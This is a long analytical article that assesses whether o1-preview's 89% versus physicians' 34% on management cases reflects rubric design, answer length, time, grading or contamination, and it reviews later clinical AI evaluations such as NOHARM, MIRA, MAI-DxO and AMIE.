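This does not show that length hardly matters. The rate describes physicians, few of whom could have typed close to 16,000 characters in the time they had, and it may not hold for answers that long. The caps on each question should make the effect of length level off, since a sixth good factor earns nothing if the maximum is three.

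The rate is also an average over very different kinds of text. A physician who writes 300 characters to justify a decision may earn no points for them, whereas "TSH, electrolytes" takes 17 characters and earns 2 points on the heart-rhythm rubric, or almost 9 percentage points. o1-preview could have gained far more from length than the physicians did if its extra text consisted mainly of short items like these, and less if it consisted mainly of explanations. Individual answers can also depart far from the average. The two physicians' answers in the table differ by about 2,350 characters, which would correspond to 7 percentage points at the trial's rate, but their scores differ by 57. Goh and colleagues chose them as examples of a high and a low score, so a large difference is expected.

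Adjusting for length can also remove part of a real effect. Someone who thinks of more sensible things to do for a patient will usually write more, and in that case the extra length results from better reasoning. Some of the drop from 6.5 to 3.7 points may therefore reflect real improvement in the physicians' plans.

Adding o1-preview's 15 answers to the same regression would help only if their lengths overlapped with those of the physicians' answers. If nearly all of them were longer, no calculation could separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. Researchers could instead run an experiment in which a current model is asked to keep its answers to the length of a typical physician's, and blinded graders mark them mixed in with physicians' answers. They could also tell a second group of physicians to write down everything they would consider. If the gap shrank sharply under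 either condition, Li would be largely right about the 89%.

An easier check would use the existing answers. A physician could mark each recommendation in o1-preview's 15 answers as appropriate, unnecessary or harmful, then do the same for a sample of the trial's answers. This would show what share of the recommendations in each set a doctor would want to carry out.

### Why GPT-4's 42% is only a partial answer

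GPT-4's median score was 42% on the same cases and rubrics, which don't deduct points for wrong items. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that any language model will score highly on a rubric without deductions.

However, GPT-4 does not seem to have been especially wordy. Its published heart-rhythm answer is shorter than the higher-scoring physician's and covers most questions in two or three sentences. That answer's reconstructed score of 15 out of 23 (65%) is well above GPT-4's median, so this was probably one of its better cases. GPT-4's low scores are therefore not evidence of how an older model would score if it listed everything it could.

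Researchers could test whether o1-preview scored higher because it wrote more by giving GPT-4 the same cases with an added instruction to name every reasonable test, treatment and consideration. If GPT-4's median rose from 42% to, say, 75%, that would suggest that much of o1-preview's advantage came from writing more, while a rise to only 50% would mean that the advantage came mainly from identifying the right items to include.

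### More time per case

The physicians had an hour for up to five cases, and o1-preview had no such limit. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues adjusted for time as well as length. Each additional minute on a case was associated with a score about 0.6 percentage points higher (0.4 to 0.8). Adjusting for time alone reduced GPT-4's benefit from 6.5 points to 5.4, and adjusting for both reduced it to 3.3 (0.4 to 6.1).

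If each extra minute on a case added 0.6 points, physicians would need about 80 more minutes per case to make up 48.4 points. Even a physician who spent the whole hour on one case, instead of the average 11.5 minutes, would gain only about 29 points.

These figures are no more reliable than the ones for length. The middle half of the physicians with conventional resources spent between 7.5 and 13.6 minutes on a case, so we can infer little from the data about what they would do with an hour. Physicians also chose how to divide their time. Some who took longer were probably more thorough, but others may have been stuck, which would make extra time look less useful than it is. The rate also doesn't capture the effect of putting a case down and returning to it after reading a guideline or speaking to a colleague.

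Testing a group of physicians without a time limit would directly measure the effect of time pressure. It would also be a fairer way to compare the model with the best plan a physician can produce, though not with what a busy doctor writes in ten minutes. Time pressure probably accounts for some of the gap between 34% and 89%, but it could account for most of it only if extra time helped physicians far more than the trial's data suggest.

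### Physicians' scores from an earlier trial

Li points out that five of the six experiments compare o1-preview with historical controls, and says such comparisons can be affected by changes over time, differences between graders and the way the original participants were selected. On this view, the 55-point gap in the management experiment "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians".

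Li's summary goes further than the letter, describing the physicians in these five experiments as "scored on different cases, by different graders". The claim about cases is wrong. In the management experiment, the graders were different, but o1-preview answered the same five cases as the physicians and was graded with the same rubrics. The other comparisons with physicians also used cases that the physicians had worked on. The error may come from a chart in the article that compares o1-preview with older diagnostic programs, which did run on different sets of conference cases.

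o1-preview and the physicians answered the same cases and were scored with the same rubrics. This removes the most serious risk of a historical comparison, that one group had an easier test. Some of the remaining differences matter more than others.

The physicians' trial ended in April 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview that September. The rubrics stayed the same, so any change in medical practice in between would not have changed which answers earned points. Physicians tested today would probably have more experience with chatbots, but this would mainly affect the 41% scored by physicians with GPT-4.

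The change of graders could have inflated o1-preview's score by several points, but hardly by 48. An easy test would be to have the new graders re-mark the trial's 25 GPT-4 answers without seeing the old scores. If their median was also about 42%, differences between graders would no longer be a plausible explanation for the gap.

The trial's volunteers may not represent American generalists, but a concurrent study that recruited the same way would have the same weakness.

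Physicians typed against the clock and saw each case in parts, while o1-preview received the whole case at once. This difference in working conditions is a fair objection to the comparison, but not to historical controls in particular, because physicians recruited in 2025 would have faced the same conditions unless the researchers had also changed the test.

The emergency room experiment avoided several of these problems because it had concurrent physicians and blinded graders. Li contrasts its smaller gap, 12 to 17 percentage points at triage, with the 55 points in the management experiment. The contrast does not show that historical controls produced the difference, because the emergency room experiment also used another model, asked for diagnoses, and graded whether a list contained the right one rather than how many points a plan earned. It does show that the researchers knew how to run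 a blinded comparison with physicians, and a similar one for management would have been much harder to dispute.

### Whether the lead is largest where lists earn points

Li also argues that, across the whole study, AI has the largest advantage where scoring rewards long lists and little or no advantage where it measures "focused clinical judgment". Li calls this pattern evidence that the type of rubric affects the results more than is acknowledged in the abstract.

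The pattern is much less clear when all the comparisons with physicians are viewed together. In the table, R-IDEA is a 10-point scale for how well someone documents their reasoning, and "cannot-miss" diagnoses are dangerous conditions that a doctor should consider at triage.

| Measure | Does a longer list earn more? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grey Matters management cases | Yes, up to a maximum for each question | 89% for o1-preview, 34% for physicians |
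| Share of cannot-miss diagnoses included | Yes | No significant lead for o1-preview |
| Conference cases, first diagnosis named | No | o1-preview ahead of physicians on 101 cases |
| R-IDEA | Not directly; it rewards written explanation | Perfect scores for o1-preview on 78 of 80 write-ups, for attending physicians on 28 of 80 |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | No, because only three diagnoses and three next steps count | 97% for o1-preview, 74% for physicians; adjusted lead not significant |
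| Probability estimates | No, the answer is a number | Smaller average error for o1-preview than for clinicians on 11 of 12 estimates |
| Emergency room, triage | Only up to five diagnoses | 67.1% for o1, 55.3% and 50.0% for two physicians |

Brodeur and colleagues scored cannot-miss diagnoses by counting how many from a list of dangerous diagnoses for each case appeared in the answer, so naming more diagnoses could raise the score but never lower it. Li counts this as a test of focused judgement, but it is one of the measures that reward lists most directly, and o1-preview had no significant lead on it. That result does not support the gradient, although the experiment could easily have missed a moderate lead because each group gave only 16 to 18 answers.

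The probability questions can't be answered with lists, and o1-preview still did better than the clinicians on most of them. After a positive mammogram, for example, its estimates were wrong by an average of 3.5 percentage points and the clinicians' by 47.6. Its average error was larger than theirs only for a urinary infection after a positive test. Li is right that both often overestimated the chance of disease, but their errors differed greatly in size.

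The large difference in perfect scores on the write-ups is hard to explain by o1-preview listing more tests or diagnoses. R-IDEA has a maximum of 10 points across four areas of written reasoning, which limits how much a model can gain that way. The difference would fit a broader theory that o1-preview does especially well where graders reward full written answers. A physician who reasons well but writes a brief note would lose points on R-IDEA and on the management rubrics for similar reasons. However, the two results are not on the same scale, because a count of perfect scores can exaggerate a small difference. If most attending physicians had scored 9 out of 10, few would have had perfect scores.

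o1-preview's lead was much smaller in the landmark cases, where participants could name only a few items. This is limited evidence for Li, because the physicians' median there was already 74%, so no model could have beaten it by more than 26 points. o1-preview beat it by 23, or 88% of the possible gain. In the management experiment, it beat the physicians' median by 55 of a possible 66 points, or 83%, so the two results are about the same by this measure.

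Li notes that o1-preview named the right disease first in 66.3% of 101 conference cases and somewhere in its first ten diagnoses in 81.2%. That gain of about 15 points does come from having a longer list. But Brodeur and colleagues report that the model also beat the physicians when only the first diagnosis counted.

In the emergency room cases, every participant could list at most five diagnoses, and the blinding procedure removed all explanations. o1 still had a clear lead at triage, so long-winded answers are unlikely to explain its success. However, a participant who listed five diagnoses still had an advantage over one who listed only two or three.

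The gap in this experiment narrowed as doctors learned more about each patient, and Li also argues that the AI loses its advantage in the orders, examination and treatment that follow triage. That would make its lead in management hard to explain, since the Grey Matters vignettes give a well-organized account of the patient and the gap there is the largest in the study. The rubrics may have inflated that gap, or additional facts may help physicians find a diagnosis more than they help them plan care. The experiments differ in too many ways to choose between these explanations.

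The gradient does not hold as Li states it, because o1-preview did well on several measures where lists cannot raise the score and had no significant lead on one where they can. These results don't weaken Li's more specific criticism of the management rubrics, which is based on how they award points and not on the other experiments.

### Five cases adapted from a public podcast

Goh and colleagues acknowledge that a wider variety of cases could have changed their trial's results. It could also have changed o1-preview's lead.

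The small number of cases also makes it harder to check whether o1-preview's training data included them or similar material, and a memorized answer would look like reasoning. The cases came from a podcast, and at least one episode on a very similar problem was online months before o1-preview's pretraining ended in October 2023.

Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, said in a comment published by the Science Media Centre that such contamination was unlikely but could not be completely ruled out. He relied on the comparison of o1-preview's diagnostic accuracy on conference cases from before and after the cutoff. That comparison did not include the management cases, and its result is imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points in favour of the newer cases to 23 points in favour of the older ones, so exposure could still have helped considerably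 even with diagnosis.

There is reason to expect a smaller effect for management, because the podcast did not contain the trial's exact questions or rubrics. A listener could learn some medicine from a discussion of when to start a blood thinner after surgery, but would not learn that the rubric gave 2 points for the patient's preference and 1 for the cost of a monitor.

The episodes could still have helped o1-preview more than an ordinary textbook would. They came from the same teaching series as the cases, so they may include options and considerations similar to those the panels later put in the rubrics. GPT-4's low score does not rule this out, since GPT-4 is older and may not have been trained on the same episodes.

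o1-preview's median of 97% on the unreleased landmark cases provides some indirect reassurance. It evidently did not need to have seen a case to score highly with physician graders, though most of the points there were for diagnosis.

A direct test would change a fact in a case so that the right decision is reversed. In the heart-rhythm case, for instance, researchers could add that the woman had recently had a brain haemorrhage, which would make a full dose of the blood thinner apixaban much more dangerous. A model that still recommended it would be repeating a familiar answer. Researchers could also write new cases on problems the podcast had never covered and keep them private. If they wrote at least 20 or 30, they could address the small sample at the same time.

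### Written cases and the authors' response

Some critics object more to the use of written cases than to the scores. In *AI can reason like a physician—what comes next?*, a commentary *Science* published alongside the study, Hopkins and Cornelisse (2026) write that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor", in a passage Li's letter quotes. They consider matching physicians on real clinical tasks fundamentally harder.

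Brodeur and colleagues largely agree. They write that clinicians had carefully tidied up the cases in several of their tests, that some questions were originally meant for teaching, and that both may make AI models look better than they would with messy clinical data. The Grey Matters cases fit that description closely. Whoever wrote the case of the woman with atrial fibrillation had already decided which facts mattered and asked in turn about the blood thinner, the drug and the monitor, whereas physicians on a ward also have to notice that these decisions need to be made.

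The physicians received the same tidy cases, so the tidiness alone does not explain why o1-preview scored higher, but it does limit what the higher score can predict. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, told Science Media Centre that the right treatment for one patient may be wrong for another even when the medical facts are very similar. A rubric can give points for mentioning a patient's preferences, as the heart-rhythm rubric does, but it cannot show whether the model would have discovered those preferences or changed the plan because of them.

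None of the five British experts who commented there mentioned the 89%, and only Wei Xing discussed the other management scores. Carneiro objected to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in the press release, because the task had been to offer diagnoses as a second opinion, not to manage patients. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at the University of Edinburgh, called for studies of whether such systems help clinicians avoid unnecessary tests, which the management rubrics could not measure. Harrison disclosed being an editor at the journal *NEJM AI*, where the study's senior authors are also editors.

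Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build a rival medical AI model, was the most positive about the methods. He called the evaluation "exemplary" and listed "validated rubrics" among its strengths. R-IDEA had been validated, but nobody had tested the validity of the Grey Matters rubrics outside the trial.

Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, defended it in general terms in an interview published on 15 June 2026, after Li had posted the letter. Narang (2026) reports in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that Rodman described the study as a validation of the models' diagnostic performance, which he said was "not just an artifact" of vignettes and similar tests but held with real clinical data. He added that this did not mean deploying a model would make a difference to patients. The interview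 does not cover answer length, penalties or the different graders.

Rodman's argument is a good reply to critics who suspect that o1-preview can only solve tidy diagnostic puzzles, since the full o1 model also did well with real emergency records. The argument does not extend to management, because o1 gave only diagnoses for the emergency patients. Shortly after describing those patients, Narang writes that the model outperformed physicians at recommending medications and at overall case management. But the study did not test treatment plans on real records, so the 89% lacks similar support.

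## Later tests of AI management decisions that count harm, cost or real cases

Several research teams have since tested AI systems on management decisions in ways that answer some of the objections to the 89%. Most had physicians do the same task at the same time, and some deducted credit for harmful or unnecessary steps. None of these teams gave newer models the five Grey Matters cases, so their results can't be compared directly with the 89%. o1-preview is more than two years old, and newer models have long since replaced it.

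### Deducting for harmful advice

The test most like Grey Matters is NOHARM, a set of 100 cases that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues described in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026). Their team overlaps with the earlier ones. Ethan Goh, Jonathan Chen and Adam Rodman are the senior authors, and Priyank Jain, who graded o1-preview's management answers, is a co-author.

The cases come from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent electronically to specialists in 2023 and 2024, with details changed to protect patients. One doctor asked whether a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma could continue an immunotherapy drug after a severe reaction to an infusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs. Wu and colleagues present that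 advice as an example of a weaker answer, but it would lose no points on a Grey Matters rubric.

For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should recommend the action, 3 or less means a doctor should not, and anything between is uncertain. The further a rating is from 5, the more serious the mistake of going against it. Leaving out an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, could cause severe harm. Mild, moderate and severe mistakes have weights of 1, 8 and 24, so forgetting a minor piece of advice counts far less than missing an essential test.

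Two measures make up the final score. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that an answer includes. Precision is the weighted share of its recommendations that were appropriate, counting only those that match an action on the list. The score, called F1, combines them:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

If the appropriate actions in a case have a total weight of 44 and an answer covers 34 of it, the answer's recall is 77%. If it recommends nothing inappropriate, its F1 is 87%. Adding one recommendation that could do moderate harm lowers the F1 to 79%, and adding one that could do severe harm instead lowers it to 67%.

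Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system. By this measure, even the worst system was somewhat safer than doing nothing, which would have carried that risk in 37% of cases. Commercial tools that search medical literature before answering made the fewest errors that could cause severe harm.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This gives some support to rubrics that reward thoroughness, because a short plan can be dangerous if it leaves out an essential step. But the share is probably somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues found that the AI grader often counted a step as missing when an answer implied it but didn't state it.

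NOHARM is a better test of dangerous advice than of wasteful advice. The physicians who rated the actions considered only medical harm to the patient, not financial cost, and many wasteful actions fell into the "uncertain" category, which has a third of the normal weight. Wu and colleagues also tried penalizing long answers, which barely changed the ranking of the models. This suggests that the best models did not beat the others just by writing more, but it does not show how much length contributed to their lead over physicians.

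### Physicians with and without GPT-5.4

In April 2026 the same team had 101 attending physicians from across the United States write plans for NOHARM cases. Each physician completed six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The instructions asked for comprehensive plans and closely matched a prompt the team gave the models, so physicians had less reason than in the Grey Matters trial to wonder how much to write.

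Wu and colleagues found that physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but physicians with AI still scored below leading models working alone. This agrees in direction with the 89% versus 34% result. The test deducts credit for harmful recommendations and uses the same grading system for physicians and models.

The result for physicians with AI differs from that of the 2023–2024 trial, where physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. The chat records help explain this result, as physicians who used the assistant sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their final plans. If they had added all its recommendations to their own, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's recommendations in those chats alone.

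So the physicians and GPT-5.4 each caught things that the other missed. The physicians also ignored much good advice, which counts against the idea that doctors generally defer to AI, at least in this trial. But the calculation is a best case because it assumes that physicians would adopt every suggestion, and a doctor who did that in practice would have no safeguard against the bad ones.

### Ordering tests in a simulated hospital record

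Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested an AI agent called MIRA that could act inside a simulated health record. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used o1-preview to plan its next steps. The study gives some further evidence about o1-preview, but it can't isolate that model's contribution.

The researchers used the records of 574 emergency patients from Beth Israel Deaconess, who each had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. Another AI model played the patient and used the doctors' notes to answer questions. MIRA had to request examinations and tests, prescribe drugs, book procedures and arrange admission. Two groups of physicians in Germany each covered 311 of the cases using the same tools. One group had four board-certified doctors, and the other had six doctors with mixed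 experience.

Unlike on a Grey Matters rubric, ordering everything was a poor strategy. Ferber and colleagues compared each set of orders with what the hospital had actually ordered, using a measure called the Tversky distance:

*distance = 1 − shared / (shared + 2 × extra + missed)*

"Shared" is the number of tests that appear in both sets, and each extra test counts twice as much as a missed one. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. Suppose the hospital ran 10 tests. A doctor who orders 6 of them and 2 others has a distance of 0.57. A doctor who orders all 10 and 20 others misses nothing but has a worse distance, 0.80.

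| Type of test | MIRA | Board-certified physicians | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | 0.607 | 0.784 | 0.730 |
| Imaging | 0.508 | 0.628 | 0.572 |
| Microbiology | 0.640 | 0.677 | 0.660 |

MIRA was closer to the hospital's choices on all three, although the differences for microbiology were not statistically significant. The board-certified physicians requested 28.3% of the blood tests the hospital had run, while MIRA requested 51.1%. Some of that gap may reflect how many tests a busy person is willing to select individually. The simulated record had no ready-made panels, so a doctor who wanted a routine blood count had to pick its components one by one from a list of 246 tests. Typed answers in the Grey Matters trial raised a similar problem.

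The imaging result is harder to explain that way. Physicians requested a larger share of the hospital's scans than MIRA did (61.5% for the board-certified group against 55.3% for MIRA). But they also ordered more scans that the hospital had not, so their choices matched the hospital's less closely overall.

MIRA also did better than the board-certified physicians on treatment. Among patients both had diagnosed correctly, it requested 53.5% of the procedures the hospital had recorded, while the physicians requested 38.3%. Its drug treatment followed guidelines more often, by an average of 35 percentage points. A physician checked the prescriptions for 56 of MIRA's patients and found no serious drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function. The physician found three duplicate orders and considered all of them clinically reasonable.

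In a separate experiment, Ferber and colleagues tested whether a modified version of MIRA could identify patients who could safely go home. The *Science* emergency room experiment could not address this question. Of 80 patients with pneumonia or a clot in the lung, 38 needed admission, and MIRA admitted them all. It also admitted 9 of the other 42, including 6 of the 20 patients with a clot who could have been discharged. It is reassuring that MIRA sent home nobody who needed admission, but the extra admissions would matter in a crowded hospital. The researchers judged these decisions against standard risk scores, not against physicians.

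Agreement with the hospital's choices is also an imperfect measure of good care. The records date from 2008 to 2019, and a German physician may have sound reasons for treating a patient differently than a Boston hospital did. MIRA's lead could partly reflect its familiarity with American practice. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that the records might have been in the models' training data, although access to them requires registration.

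### Putting a price on tests

Microsoft researchers addressed excessive testing more directly in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game in which the player starts with little information and has to ask for the rest. Every question and test adds to a running bill. Their system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of clinicians who decide together what to request next.

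Using OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that followed o1, MAI-DxO got more diagnoses right than physicians did and spent 20% less. It also spent 70% less than o3 used without the panel, so o3 alone spent about 2.7 times as much as the physicians. This suggests that the objection about excessive testing is well founded, at least for a reasoning model with no instructions to economize, and that better instructions can largely solve the problem.

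The physicians spent less than o3 but reached the right diagnosis far less often. Giving up early also reduces spending, so their lower costs don't necessarily show better judgement. The game also stops at the diagnosis, so it measures the choice of tests but not treatment or follow-up. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that *Science* published a study of the system on 22 October 2026. The costs were still estimates from a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish what would happen to patients.

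### Three visits with a patient actor

Google's AMIE is a conversational system that must get the facts from the patient before it can plan care. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, tested a version of it on 100 scenarios, each with three visits. Trained actors played the patients over text chat, returning with new symptoms, test results or responses to treatment. The actors went through each scenario once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India. AMIE and the physicians could consult the same 627 clinical guidelines. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, in 2026.

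Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated 88% of its plans as appropriate after the first visit, against 74% of the physicians' plans. The difference was no longer significant at the second and third visits. AMIE kept a clear lead in how precisely it described treatments, with 94% of its plans rated precise enough at the first visit, against 67% of the physicians'. Precision matters because patients need to take the right dose, but a physician with a low rating may have known the dose and not typed it.

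The specialists also judged whether each plan avoided inappropriate investigations. AMIE's plans did so in 79% of cases at the second visit and 83% at the third, compared with 83% and 86% for the physicians. AMIE was ahead on several other measures but not on this one, where the differences could easily be due to chance.

Palepu and colleagues also had specialists and actors rate ten of the twelve features of management reasoning that Cook, Stephenson and colleagues had identified, including shared decision-making and adjusting the plan over time. Typically, about half of the comparisons were ties, AMIE was better in 42% and the physicians were better in 8%. The format probably favoured AMIE, because physicians rarely consult with patients by typing. The researchers had also written the course of each illness in advance, so a poor plan at the first visit could not make the patient worse at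 the second.

### Real patients at an urgent care clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic between April and November 2025. Peter Brodeur is a lead author of both this study and the *Science* study. AMIE, now running on Gemini 2.5, interviewed 100 patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched for safety problems. The analysis included the 98 patients who attended their appointments.

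After each conversation, AMIE wrote a management plan, which the researchers kept from both the patient and the clinician. They took the clinician's plan from the patient's chart, put both plans into the same format, and had three physicians rate them without knowing which was which. The raters guessed the source correctly 59% of the time, not much better than chance. This blinding makes the comparison much stricter than the one that produced the 89% versus 34% result.

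The raters found no significant difference in how appropriate or safe the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective. The Grey Matters rubrics give little credit for either quality.

The clinicians could examine the patient and read the full medical record, while AMIE had only the chat. They also received AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, although 16 of the 60 who answered a survey had not had a chance to look at them. AMIE might have produced more practical plans with the same information. But the clinicians were at a disadvantage in the ratings, because they wrote their notes to care for patients, not to score well with raters. The study found no significant difference among 98 patients, but it could have missed a modest advantage for either side.

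The researchers reviewed patients' charts eight weeks after the visit, mainly to establish the final diagnosis. Nobody carried out AMIE's plans, so the study can't show whether following them would have sped up recovery, reduced side effects or lowered patients' costs.

### Newer models when the options are already listed

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moved from possible diagnoses through tests to management. The original questions ask readers to select every correct option, and a model earned full credit only if it included all the correct options and no wrong ones.

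Management was one of the models' stronger areas. They did worse at listing possible diagnoses, where most answers were not fully correct. The leading group included GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Google's Gemini 3.0 models. No physicians took the test, so the results only compare the models with each other.

Models designed for reasoning were about 4 percentage points more accurate than the others across all question types. This gap is much smaller than o1-preview's adjusted lead of 41 points over GPT-4 on the Grey Matters cases. One possible explanation is that o1-preview was especially good at thinking of items to include, which matters much less when the options are already listed. However, Rao and colleagues switched off the reasoning setting wherever a model had one, which would have reduced the gap between reasoning models and the others. Every model's average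 accuracy was also between 81% and 90%, so the gap could not have been large.

### Comparison with the 89% and 34%

| Study | Physicians tested on the same task | Effect of unnecessary or harmful steps | Patient follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (NOHARM) | 101 | Lower the score, with more weight for serious harm | None |
| Ferber and colleagues (MIRA) | Two groups, of 4 and 6 | Extra tests count double | None; compared with past hospital care |
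| *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (MAI-DxO) | Yes | Each test adds to the bill | None |
| Palepu and colleagues (AMIE with actors) | 21 | Specialists rate inappropriate tests separately | Scripted return visits |
| Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (AMIE in clinic) | The patients' own clinicians | Raters judge safety, practicality and cost-effectiveness | Chart review at eight weeks |
| Rao and colleagues | None | Wrong options prevent full credit | None |

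Like the *Science* study, the studies with written or simulated cases mostly found that AI did better than physicians. AI systems outscored physicians in NOHARM and on most of MIRA's tasks, and AMIE did at least as well as physicians in tests with patient actors. Two of these tests penalize wrong or excessive recommendations, so the lack of such penalties in the *Science* study is unlikely to be the only reason o1-preview scored higher.

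Physicians have also scored low outside the Grey Matters cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians chose treatments to support circulation in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Five experts had scored every option beforehand, and physicians working without AI advice picked the best one in 106 of 225 decisions (47%). They did not have to write a list, so brevity cannot explain the result. However, the researchers deliberately used complex cases, and their own AI model also did worse on those.

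In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, o3 and several other models outscored local clinicians in Kenya on most measures of quality, including safety. The models' answers were much longer, which may have helped them include more, but raters found little irrelevant content in either group's answers. Longer answers can therefore add useful material as well as padding, but a test with no length limit can't show how well a model sets priorities.

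The later studies give much less support for the size of the gap. Their results can't be compared directly, because a 14-point difference in the share of appropriate plans and a 55-point difference in rubric points measure different things. But in the study with actors, AMIE's lead on overall appropriateness faded after the first visit, and with real patients its plans had no significant lead on any measure and were behind on two. The clinic study used a different model and gave its clinicians more information, so it does not refute the 89%. However, it is the only one of these studies to compare AI plans with the care clinicians were giving real patients at the time.
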